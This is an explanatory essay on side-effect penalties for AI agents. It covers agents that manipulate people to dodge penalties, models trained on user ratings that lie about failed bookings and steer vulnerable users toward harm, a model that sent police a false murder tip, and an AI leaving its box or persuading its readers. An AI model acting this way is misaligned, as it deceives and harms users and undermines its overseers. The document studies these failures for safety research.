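In the vase example, M pushes the vase at step 1. The vase would have stayed where it was if M had stopped beforehand, so M is penalized for moving it. By step 2, the vase is within Hugh's reach whether M continues or stops. He breaks it in both simulations, so the breakage adds nothing to M's penalty.

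The result depends on what Hugh does inside the simulations. If the first simulation at step 1 runs long enough and Hugh can respond to what he sees, he notices the vase and breaks it. He doesn't break it in the simulation without the push, so M is penalized for the breakage after all, as it would be under a stepwise baseline with look-ahead. One way to prevent this is to have Hugh behave in both simulations as if he had seen only the steps before t. His response to the push then first appears at step 2, where it occurs in both simulations.

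### A vase that M pushes and catches

Comparing step by step creates a new error. Suppose M pushes a vase off a table, certain that it can catch the vase, and then catches it. The vase would break if M stopped right after the push, but not if M stopped before it. The push therefore adds a broken vase to M's penalty, even though the vase never breaks.

To correct this, Turner keeps only the effects that also occur when M carries out the whole plan:

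penalized effects = effects(Hugh, M) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(Hugh, M:t) − effects(Hugh, M:t−1)]

The penalty counts an effect if one of M's steps causes it and it also occurs, at the same time, in the final outcome. For a plan with a single step, this is the same as the first formula. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but doesn't depend on how many people Hugh represents.

M escapes the penalty only for damage that would have happened anyway to the same objects, in the same way and at the same moment. Turner considered this an advantage. If an asteroid were about to destroy everything on Earth, M would still be penalized for damage it did before the impact.

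The correction also has a drawback, because it makes M's penalty depend on finishing the plan. If somebody switches M off while the vase is in the air, the vase breaks. Turner later listed what an impact measure should do, and included penalizing plans that would cause great damage if the agent stopped halfway. Turner's example was juggling bombs, which shouldn't count as low impact just because the juggler is good at it.

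### Getting Hugh to do it

The final formula was supposed to free M from responsibility for Hugh's choices. Turner concluded that it did, and that this made the penalty useless whenever M can manipulate Hugh.

Suppose M gets a higher score if the vase is broken. M is penalized if it smashes the vase itself, but it can instead push the vase toward Hugh and tell him there is a key inside. If Hugh breaks it to get the key, M is penalized only for moving the vase and making a sound. Turner calls it scapegoating when an agent has others cause the effects for which it would otherwise be penalized.

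Turner described two ways M could get Hugh to carry out its plan. If M can reach Hugh's mind only through what he sees and hears, it can threaten him with something so bad that he complies. If nothing protects Hugh's mind from M, M can use more direct coercion. Turner noted that threats wouldn't work on someone with a "flat" utility function, who is indifferent between all outcomes. If M knows that Hugh is like this and can't tamper with his mind, the formula gives it no new reason to interfere with him. Real people care about outcomes, so this exception is of little use.

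M is less of a worry if its goals already match what people want. The formula seems to leave those goals unchanged, and M protects objects from other people only as far as its own plans require. But Turner thought that an M with bad goals would remain about as dangerous as before, since it could use the workarounds. That is a serious defect, because designers add side-effect penalties in case they have got the goals wrong.

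The same loophole can involve other machines. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument by Armstrong about subagents, which are separate agents that the first agent builds. Some penalties measure impact by how much the agent's own abilities change. Building a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid a penalty for losing abilities, but the agent can avoid a penalty for gaining power by building a subagent that gains the power instead. The subagent has to be outside the agent's control by the time it starts to act, because otherwise its actions count as the agent's own. A person the agent has persuaded seems to meet that condition already, without the agent having to build anything.

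### Slow effects and unpredictable ones

Krakovna liked the step-by-step comparison but raised two objections to it in the comments under Turner's post.

One problem is that the penalty can miss delayed effects. Suppose M puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it a few steps later. As with the vase dropped from a high-rise, by the time the vase breaks, the outcome used for comparison already includes the breakage, so M isn't penalized for it. Krakovna pointed out that influencing people works the same way.

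At the time, Turner was working with a penalty based on a whitelist, a list of permitted changes. The designer could leave "vase near belt becomes vase on belt" off the list, so that M would be penalized for putting the vase there. But that penalty would be wrong in a vase factory, where the belt carries vases to the next stage of production. To decide correctly, the designer needs to know where each belt goes and what the task is, which Krakovna called "a big ask".

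Turner replied that both simulations were meant to run indefinitely, so M would be penalized for the breakage once, and admitted that the post hadn't explained this.

This answers the objection for vases, but it makes the treatment of Hugh more awkward. To penalize M for what the belt does but not for what Hugh does, the simulation has to include everything that happens after M's action except what Hugh does because of it. M therefore has to distinguish people from conveyor belts and treat them differently. Krakovna had also suggested replacing Hugh in the formula with the environment as a whole, because things other than people can react to M. But if M is not penalized for reactions of any kind, the belt's movement could count as a reaction too, and M could break as many vases as it likes without penalty by putting them on belts.

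Running the simulations for longer doesn't solve every problem with delay. An agent with a stepwise penalty still has no reason to close the front door it left open. In a worse case that Vika describes, a car that has already been penalized for accelerating has no reason to brake for a pedestrian. A forecasting agent could be in the same position if it discovers an error in figures it sent out yesterday. Staff are already using those figures to plan, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to send a correction.

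Real simulations also have to stop at some point. Naiff and Goel consider letting an agent choose its actions for a whole window of time and comparing the result with doing nothing. They find that the agent has a reason to undo its effects within the window and isn't penalized for effects that arrive after it closes. Even if a penalty counted people's reactions, a short window would miss many of them. For example, it might include a hospital changing its roster, which can take a week, but not the hospital training new nurses, which takes years.

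Krakovna also objected that M wouldn't be penalised for butterfly effects that are too difficult to model, so it would have an incentive to act through them. Turner agreed that modelling them would demand a lot of M. Turner's formula is also particularly sensitive to errors, because it requires an exact match. If M's simulation has Hugh breaking a vase a minute later than the real Hugh does, the two breakages don't match. Turner suggested that a machine that isn't omniscient could compare how likely an effect is with and without its action, but didn't develop the idea.

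Designers can't count unpredictable effects in full. Naiff and Goel explain that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and the world's later history changes. If the penalty counted all of that, it would be extremely large for every action. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they conclude that a penalty should count only predictable impact, deliberately exempting unpredictable effects.

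This loophole seems narrower than the one through people, because M can use an effect to raise its score only if it can predict how the effect will help. If M predicts that a rumor will lower a share price, the penalty can count that predicted fall. The loophole remains open when M predicts the useful part of an effect but the penalty measures something else. For example, M might confidently predict that a rumor will make some official resign, but not which one. A penalty that tracks each official separately would measure only a small change in each one's chance of resigning, while one that counts resignations would measure the whole effect.

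### Is there a continuum between the two faults?

Turner didn't regard scapegoating as a mistake in the formula. "It appears that impact measures exist on a continuum", Turner wrote. At one end, M is held responsible for everything, including what other people do because of it, so it has a reason to keep them in stasis. At the other end, M isn't held responsible for other people's actions, which is acceptable only if nobody can corrupt them.

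Turner works through a few formulas and finds clinginess in one and scapegoating in another, but does not prove that every formula must have one of these problems. The post calls the trade-off "potentially" fundamental, and Turner thought it quite likely that a better formulation existed. Turner guessed that it might use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The method considers every order in which the participants could have joined, and averages how much each one adds on joining. The vase breaks only if M pushes it and Hugh hits it, so whoever joins second adds the whole breakage. M comes second in half of the orders, so it is responsible for half of the breakage. This method is principled, but it still only picks a point on the continuum.

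A narrower version of the claim is easy to prove. If a penalty depends only on the size of M's own actions and on how much people do in response, it penalizes sensible rostering as much as an equal amount of panic. A designer who increases the penalty to discourage the panic therefore discourages the rostering equally. The proof doesn't apply to a penalty that considers how M influenced people, or to one that measures something other than effects.

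Filan wrote a test case for each fault. In Coercing Impact, an agent can make a tasty sandwich, which is nearly the best outcome according to its goal. The best outcome requires nanobots that eat the world, which the agent can either release itself or cause people to build by saying something to them. The agent should make the sandwich. But if the penalty doesn't count what people do in response, the agent is penalized only for speaking. That may change the world less than making a sandwich does, in which case manipulating people becomes the best option.

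Filan reported that every published method he knew of makes the sandwich. This is reassuring about those methods, but it isn't evidence that leaving reactions out is safe, because the methods presumably pass by counting the nanobots regardless of who builds them. Turner later made the related point that an agent can scapegoat others only if the penalty tries to assign credit and singles out certain things in the world as agents, and most penalties do neither.

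Filan thought that the same methods failed Supervisor Manipulation, where the system might interfere with the person giving it orders, and he cited Turner's trade-off as an explanation. He also noticed that most methods leave people alone in the Sushi case and still pass Coercing Impact, so they avoid the trade-off at least some of the time. He suggested that Supervisor Manipulation might be harder because changing the supervisor's orders also changes what the system does next.

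The pattern is even weaker if Filan was right to withdraw his argument that stepwise penalties fail Supervisor Manipulation. A stepwise penalty with look-ahead could then pass both tests. It would penalize the agent for persuading people to build nanobots, because they would build them even if the agent did nothing further. It also wouldn't give the agent a reason to interfere with tomorrow's orders.

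Such a penalty would still make the agent choose its words so that people react as little as possible. Krakovna considered this desirable overall, because it also keeps the agent from channelling its impact through butterfly effects. Turner agreed that it would be a good property in a reasonable person, but worried about an agent that acts in advance to constrain everyone's reactions as tightly as it can.

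Krakovna had also proposed a different trade-off in the comments under the original post. On this account, the step-by-step comparison keeps the agent from undoing its own work but allows it to manipulate people, while the plain inaction baseline prevents manipulation but allows the agent to undo its work. Krakovna wondered whether some combination could prevent both, but nobody in that discussion found one.

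### The hospital forecast with a lower reaction weight

In the hospital formula, the reaction weight w represents Turner's continuum. At w = 0 the penalty ignores everything the staff do, and the score is u − μD. The plain forecast and the forecast with the discouraging note both score 10 − μ, so the AI no longer gains anything by discouraging anyone. But if the AI gives the forecast and also persuades the hospital to restrict admissions, it scores higher, at 12 − μ.

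Persuasion and the plain forecast incur the same penalty, because the AI's only direct action in either case is sending text. Persuasion therefore scores two points higher at every μ. When μ is above 12, the AI stays silent, so no penalty weight makes it send the plain forecast and leave admissions alone.

The AI has reason to try even if it is unlikely to persuade anyone. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and failure doesn't lower the AI's score, trying raises the score by 0.1 points on average. In practice, the hospital might cancel the contract after a few strange messages about turning patients away, but the penalty doesn't account for that risk.

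A compromise between 0 and 1 seems worth trying. With μ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Option | w = 0 | w = 0.005 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague forecast | 2 | 1.995 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Plain accurate forecast | 9 | 8.9 | 8 | −1 | −11 |
| Accurate forecast with a discouraging note | 9 | 8.99 | 8.9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accurate forecast, plus restricted admissions | 11 | 10 | 1 | −89 | −189 |

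Restricting admissions scores higher than the discouraging note when 11 − 200w is greater than 9 − 2w, so when w is below 2/198, or about 0.01. Above that value, up to w = 1, the note scores highest. The plain forecast never scores highest. It ties with the note at w = 0, where restricting admissions scores higher than both, and it scores 18w lower than the note at any higher weight.

Changing μ as well doesn't help. The four options that involve sending something all have the same direct effect, so the choice between them depends only on the product μw. Restricting admissions scores best when μw is below 1/99, and the note scores best when it is above. Lowering w therefore has the same effect on that choice as lowering μ, but it doesn't change the penalty for direct effects. That would matter if the AI could also do things like reprogram the hospital's computers.

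The plain forecast loses at every weight partly because, in the table, the discouraging note neither lowers the AI's accuracy nor adds to its direct effect. Suppose the designer instead deducts one point for discouraging staff, for example whenever a reviewer finds such a note. With μ = 1, the plain forecast then scores higher than the note when w is below 1/18 (about 0.056) and higher than restricting admissions when w is above 1/90 (about 0.011), so the AI sends the plain forecast when w is between those values. At w = 0.03, the forecast scores 8.4, compared with 7.94 for the note and 5 for restricting admissions.

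So an intermediate weight can work with a small deduction. In this example, any deduction above 0.2 points leaves some range of weights at which the plain forecast scores best, whereas at w = 1 even 18 points were not enough. A low reaction weight reduces what the AI gains by discouraging people, so a smaller deduction can deter it. But the reviewer has to catch the late emails and buried appendices as well as the notes.

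The range also exists only because the harmful reaction in the table is ten times as large as the useful one. Suppose the AI could gain the same two points by persuading a single clerk to record some of this month's patients under next month, so that the totals match the forecast. Falsifying the records might take 5 units of human activity, compared with 20 for reorganising the rosters. At μ = 1, falsification would then score higher than the plain forecast at every reaction weight, and its lead would grow from 2 points at w = 0 to 17 at w = 1.

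Finally, the AI tries to influence admissions only because they affect its accuracy score. If it were forecasting rainfall, nothing the staff did could make it more accurate. With w = 0, it would have no reason to persuade them of anything or to discourage them from using the forecast, and the plain forecast would tie for the highest score. Leaving reactions out of the penalty is dangerous when people's actions can raise the agent's task score, as when it forecasts what they will do.

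## Experiments and incidents in which AI outputs changed what people did

In the hospital example, the AI can persuade managers to turn patients away only because the table lists that option. In real training, nobody supplies such a list, so a system has to find behaviors that raise its score by trying variations. In experiments with simulated users, systems quickly learned to influence the users this way, although influencing people might seem too indirect a route to a higher score to be found in training.

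### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users played by a second language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then adjusted the model towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth, and used the adjusted model in the next round.

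One of their four settings closely resembles the hospital with w = 0. A user who is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up gambling or skipping medication, asks the model for advice. After the model replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model's score depends partly on what users do after reading its advice.

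The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action, and users took that action much more often. Nobody had instructed it to persuade them. The model had safety training, and at the start almost all its answers were unproblematic, apart from some in this setting. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds across the four settings.

In another setting, users asked the model to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event, but the booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when told of the error. They couldn't see the tool's messages, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. It also sometimes tried to talk them out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Dissuading users in this way is much like the note that discourages hospital staff from using a forecast, except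 that no side-effect penalty was involved. The same training method taught the model to encourage an action in one setting and discourage one in another, depending on which raised the ratings.

Williams and colleagues also trained a model in a setting modelled on therapy, where users described an urge to drink, steal or hurt someone. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that those users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the urge. The model learned to encourage the gameable users while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main experiment, the gameable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible. When the only difference was a favorite color, the model still learned to give bad advice to people who liked red and good advice to people who liked blue.

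In the hardest version, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

This kind of targeting is a problem for the coarse measures that Lindner and colleagues recommend, which track only totals. If a model encourages one user to gamble and talks another out of it, the total amount of gambling may not change, in which case a penalty based on the total would count neither effect.

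Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behavior did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie, and the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. A hospital that deducted points for discouraging notes could see a similar result. Neither remedy was a side-effect penalty, because both were based on the content of conversations and neither compared what users did with what they would otherwise have done.

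Williams and colleagues ran all of this in simulation and set it up so that harmful influence was rewarded. They acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a world in which harmful choices reliably lead to better ratings. The results therefore show that training can teach a model to get better ratings by influencing people when that works, but not how often it would work in real products. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, because training on longer ones, of up to ten turns, was too unstable. The effect did also appear in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead the real people who rate them.

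### Real conversations

Evidence from actual products is more recent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step.

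The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments, or act against their own values. They separately counted cases with signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had drafted.

Researchers found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They also found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000 conversations. The true rates are probably higher, because people who come to regret something the AI suggested may never return to the conversation to mention it.

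In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send, and the AI supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Users appeared to send these messages with little or no change. Elsewhere, some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later said the words didn't feel like their own.

The study shows that people act on what an AI writes, sometimes to their regret, but it can't show how much the AI changed what they did, because that would require knowing what they would have done without it. Someone who regrets an AI-drafted message might have sent a worse one without help, and someone who acted on a conspiracy theory might have found encouragement elsewhere. In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, users most often sought confirmation themselves, and the AI was more likely to agree with what they already thought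 than to invent something new.

Sharma and colleagues also deliberately measured something narrower than human reactions. They don't treat a change in behavior as a problem in itself, so their figures don't include, for example, someone cooking a different dinner because of a recipe from Claude.

The difference helps in judging a penalty that counts every reaction equally. Suppose that one conversation in ten leads someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and that all these reactions are the same size. Both assumptions are invented. If 0.018% of conversations lead to actions that people would disown, those actions account for less than 0.2% of the total penalty. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, more than 98% of the penalty would come from reactions that nobody minds. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty most by being less useful in ordinary conversations.

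The risk also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A single reaction weight for a general assistant would therefore have to cover very different kinds of influence.

When users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with at least a moderate risk. This finding bears most directly on the 2024 experiments, because a developer who trained directly on those ratings would be rewarding some of the behavior that the simulated users rewarded. Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed, for example, so the trend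 isn't evidence that training had taught Claude to influence people.

### A penalty on changing what people want

A much earlier experiment did test a penalty on influencing people. It used a recommender system, software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) were concerned that a system trained to keep people engaged over a long period could do so by changing their tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more material suits them. The system's usual score doesn't reflect how it has changed people, as long as they stay engaged.

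The researchers connect their work to research on side effects, and like other side-effect penalties, theirs needs a baseline. They used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed if the system had shown items at random. They treat random selection as an approximation to having no recommender. This second baseline resembles the inaction baseline, although a random selection of videos will also influence people.

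To measure how far a user has moved from a baseline, they take the items the user chose and compare how much the user values them now with how much the same person would have valued them under the baseline preferences. Suppose someone now gets 9 units of enjoyment from the videos in their feed but would have got only 2 with their original tastes. The distance is 7. With the weights that the researchers used, and after dividing by three, the score can be written as

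score = engagement − ⅓ × distance from initial preferences − ⅓ × distance from preferences under random recommendations

The whole experiment was simulated, including the users. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130°. At each of ten steps, the user saw a selection of items and was more likely to choose those that suited their taste. Their taste then shifted somewhat towards whatever would make future recommendations more enjoyable, an idea the researchers took from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable when their tastes were near 80° or 270°. A system could get more engagement from predictable users, which created an incentive to move their tastes towards those points.

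The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences. A short-sighted system considers only the next choice, while a long-term system also considers later ones.

| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
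| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region. By the end, users were choosing things that had no value to them by their original standards. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, but less.

The penalty kept the long-term system's users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that might matter to a company. The rise in the sum, from 6.33 to 16.05, is less impressive than it looks because the penalized system was optimized to increase that sum.

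A better test of the penalty hides people's preferences from the designer. The researchers recorded the simulated users' choices, trained a model to predict how their tastes would change, then trained the recommender on that model instead of on the users. With the original simulated users, this recommender's sum was 15.52, nearly as good as before. When used to evaluate systems, the predictive model overestimated the unpenalized long-term system's sum as 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that system below the penalized one.

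Users of the penalized system valued their items at 5.28 with their current tastes, but would have valued them at 6.21 with their original ones. The distance from the initial preferences is therefore −0.93, and subtracting it raises the score, so the penalty becomes a small reward for showing people what they used to like. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that blindly minimized this distance would try to keep people's preferences from changing at all, which would be a form of clinginess. The random baseline reduces the problem by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. But if a good recommendation introduces somebody to jazz, the penalty may still count the new taste against the system. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes.

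This experiment adds a penalty that applies when the system changes what people want, but not when they merely click on what it shows them. A hospital could apply the same idea. Staff who open a ward because of a plain forecast still want what they wanted before, so the forecast would add little to the penalty. If the AI persuaded managers to care more about steady numbers than about treating patients, that change would count.

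An AI can also change what people do without changing what they want. If it falsely reported a gas leak in one of the wards, managers would turn patients away because they still cared about them. A penalty that counted only changes in preferences would miss this. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulation leaves out, and say that modelling real users might take far more data. They also chose a setting in which the system had an incentive to manipulate people, and some recommenders may have no such incentive.

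### What a test of a general penalty would need

A general side-effect penalty is meant to cover any kind of change, not just changes in taste. Testing whether the penalty makes an agent clingy or manipulative requires people who respond to what the agent does. The simulated human in Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi test doesn't read or hear anything from the agent, and the moving patterns in SafeLife are not people, so neither test could show an agent making its answers useless or persuading somebody to do damage.

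The advice setting that Williams and colleagues built has most of what is needed to test a penalty that counts people's responses, and its code is public. Its simulated users decide whether to act after reading a reply, and the simulation already estimates the probability that they will. A researcher could also estimate that probability without the reply, as a baseline, and subtract the difference between the two from the model's score.

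Suppose a user who gets no advice has a 50% chance of taking up smoking. An honest answer about the risks lowers this to 10%, while a manipulative one raises it to 80%. The honest answer changes the probability by 40 percentage points and the manipulative one by 30, so a penalty that counts all reactions is larger for the honest answer. A penalty that counts no reactions is the same for both answers, so the choice depends on the ratings, which in this setting favor manipulation. These numbers are invented, and an experiment might find that honest advice usually changes behavior less than manipulation does, in which case counting reactions would work better than this example suggests.

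### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

When an effect depends on other people, its size can be hard to judge, as a 2026 incident shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions that Claude models should not have taken on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. In one case, on July 18, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending in tips.

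The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page did not describe a culprit. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Armstrong and Levinstein described this problem, that a list of forbidden actions always leaves something out.

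Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

The false tip's direct effect was to add a few sentences to a database, so a penalty that ignored human reactions would treat it much like a comment about the site's layout. Almost all the potential harm would have come from what detectives might have done in response, such as spending days on a false lead or questioning somebody who lived on that street. The other behaviors in the report didn't depend on human reactions in this way. For example, when Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, the commands affected the server directly.

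Anthropic says that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That is right if we judge by what the police did with the tip at the time, which was nothing. But the model could hardly have known in July that the tip would end up as spam. Suppose the tip had a 30% chance of reaching a detective, who would then spend 20 hours on it. Its expected effect would have been 6 hours of work.

A penalty meant to guide an agent should use the expected figure, as Armstrong and Levinstein's does by comparing probabilities, because the agent has to choose before it knows what people will do. A penalty based on actual outcomes would average out to the same figure if the agent sent many such tips during training, since some would get through. But it would not discourage a rare action whose harmful results never occurred in training.

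The tip eventually led people to do things they would not have done if the model had left the form blank. The police searched their records and issued a statement. Bot Mutiny reports that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Journalists covered the story, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to several incidents, including the tip.

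A penalty that counted every human reaction would include all of this. Most of the activity after the tip came from people discovering that it was false rather than believing it. An agent with such a penalty would have had a reason not to send the tip, but after sending it, the agent would also have had a reason to keep people from finding out it was false.

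## Exempting the answer or the wanted result

The reaction weight w applies equally to everything people do. A designer could instead exempt only the agent's answer, or only the result people asked for, and still penalize all other changes. Armstrong tried several versions of this between 2013 and 2015.

### One permitted route

In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong imagines a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporize the comet, but they lack the data to aim it. They ask a superintelligent AI, whose goal is to save all humans, for the coordinates. The AI can move around, and nobody has confined it. Armstrong wants it to supply the coordinates, do nothing else and switch itself off.

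An ordinary side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline rules this out. If the AI does nothing, the comet makes the planet uninhabitable, so correct coordinates make an enormous difference. The penalty needs to exempt that difference while still counting all others.

Armstrong measured impact by how easily someone could later tell that the AI had ever been on. Let S be a slightly blurred record of every particle in the world 50 years from now. A hypothetical reasoner, far more powerful than the AI, examines S and calculates a ratio:

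P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

The vertical bar means "given". X is the event that the signal to switch on the AI got through, ¬X is the event that it didn't, and B is everything known beforehand. If the AI has filled the solar system with machines, S is far more probable given X than given ¬X, so the ratio is huge. If the AI has left no trace, the ratio is close to 1. The AI can't see the future, so it estimates the ratio that the reasoner would find, and the penalty grows with that estimate. Armstrong admits that without an exemption, this is just a complicated way of making the AI do nothing.

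The exemption adds the AI's message, O, to both halves of the ratio:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

The top of the ratio covers worlds where the AI was on and sent the coordinates, and the bottom covers worlds where the AI was off and the same coordinates arrived anyway. The laser hits the comet in both, so humanity's survival has no effect on the ratio. But if the AI also hid a copy of itself on another computer, that copy would exist only in the worlds where the AI was on, and the ratio would rise.

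This works only if the message could arrive without the AI, so Armstrong connects the output wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce some output whenever the AI is off. That output will almost never be useful. A commenter calculated that the chance of getting one particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10^241. The formula still works, because it depends only on what the world would be like if the message did arrive.

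The tiny probability does affect how anyone would explain the message. Suppose someone learns that the AI's start signal failed but perfect coordinates arrived anyway. They could more reasonably conclude that something else, perhaps a stray cosmic ray, had switched the AI on than that the gas had typed the coordinates. The comparison worlds would then contain an active AI too, and the real AI could do a lot of damage without raising the ratio. The bottom half of the ratio therefore uses Õ instead of O, where Õ is the same message with the added condition that the gas produced it. Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with pointing out the problem.

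The commenter doubted that this condition was enough. Someone might have manipulated the gas, and even manipulation by aliens is more probable than 1 in 10^241. An AI that believed this about its comparison world might behave very strangely in the real one. The commenter suggested keeping messages extremely short. The gas would type a given 20-bit coordinate about once in a million tries, so the AI would not need to assume manipulation to explain it.

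Armstrong and Levinstein add the same exemption to their own measure of impact:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

V again stands for a set of values for the chosen facts about the world. A separate system sends random messages when the AI is off, because P(V | ¬X, O) would be undefined if O could never occur without the AI. The formula has a plain O in both places, but in the comparison world it must also be conditioned on the random system having produced the message.

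### Reactions to the permitted message

Suppose O is the plain forecast in the hospital example. If the random system printed the same forecast, staff couldn't tell the difference and would change their rosters in the same way, so the 20 units of reaction occur in both worlds and cancel. But if O is a forecast with an argument for restricting admissions, the 200 units from turning patients away also cancel. For reactions to the message, the exemption therefore has the same effect as setting w to 0, and restricting admissions again scores two points more than the plain forecast.

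The penalty still counts reactions to anything outside the message. If the AI also planted a story in the local newspaper, the penalty would include what readers did about it. This makes the exemption safer than setting w to 0 everywhere. Armstrong called the resulting AI a "no back channels for action" AI, not a reduced-impact one, and wrote in the comments that the output channel was the only unsafe part of the system. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the message itself can be very dangerous.

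A commenter doubted even the claim about back channels, arguing that the AI could do as it liked for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate human society, with false memories, and catch the light that had already left Earth.

Another commenter asked how this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single outlet. Armstrong granted that there was little difference for the moment. Others answered that a physical box can leak sound and electromagnetic waves, and that a more capable AI is better at exploiting those leaks, whereas the penalty would lead it to use that capability to avoid them. In both designs, though, somebody reads the output, and the AI can persuade that person.

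One precaution is to leave no room for persuasion. A hospital could accept only a whole number from 0 to 511, which takes nine bits, so the AI couldn't argue for restricting admissions. It could still choose the number for its effect on managers. If a forecast of 300 patients leads them to stop admitting people at 300, the forecast makes itself accurate. (Rewarding the AI only for answers that nobody reads would remove this incentive.)

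Even a laser coordinate could be harmful. A commenter suggested that the AI might aim the laser so that the asteroid shrinks, changes course and destroys a particular city. Armstrong didn't see what an AI that wanted to save humans would gain from this, which is a fair point only if the designers gave it the right goal. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in a comment on *link paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can have a safe system solve it as a mathematics problem. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, the coordinate it considers correct might affect the world in ways nobody intended.

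Armstrong also suggested a "dampener", which reduces the penalty on the channel instead of removing it. It is a reaction weight between 0 and 1 that applies only to the message. In the hospital, people react only to the message, so the dampener works no better than any other intermediate weight and still needs a small deduction for discouraging notes.

### Exempting a result instead

In *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015), Armstrong exempts a result instead of a message. The box now also contains a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If the AI is off, the emulation writes the message. Armstrong also considers replacing the emulation with a human volunteer who takes amnesia pills afterwards. Either way, a sensible message no longer proves that the AI was on. An AI designed to leave no trace will write exactly what the emulation would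 have written, so it is no more useful than the emulation.

Suppose the owners want investment advice that will make them ten million dollars within a year. The emulation has three weeks of thinking time and a 0.1% chance of success, while the AI is almost certain to succeed. Armstrong's penalty treats the owners' getting rich as given and measures how much other evidence there is that the AI was on.

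Armstrong and Levinstein describe a version that needs no emulation. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random system picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. This announcement, A, takes the place of O:

R = max |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|

Without the AI, the probability of A is 1 in 1,000. The AI can raise that probability by any amount without increasing the penalty, because the penalty compares only worlds in which the recommended stock won. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that people might have reached without it, with luck, until that result is likely.

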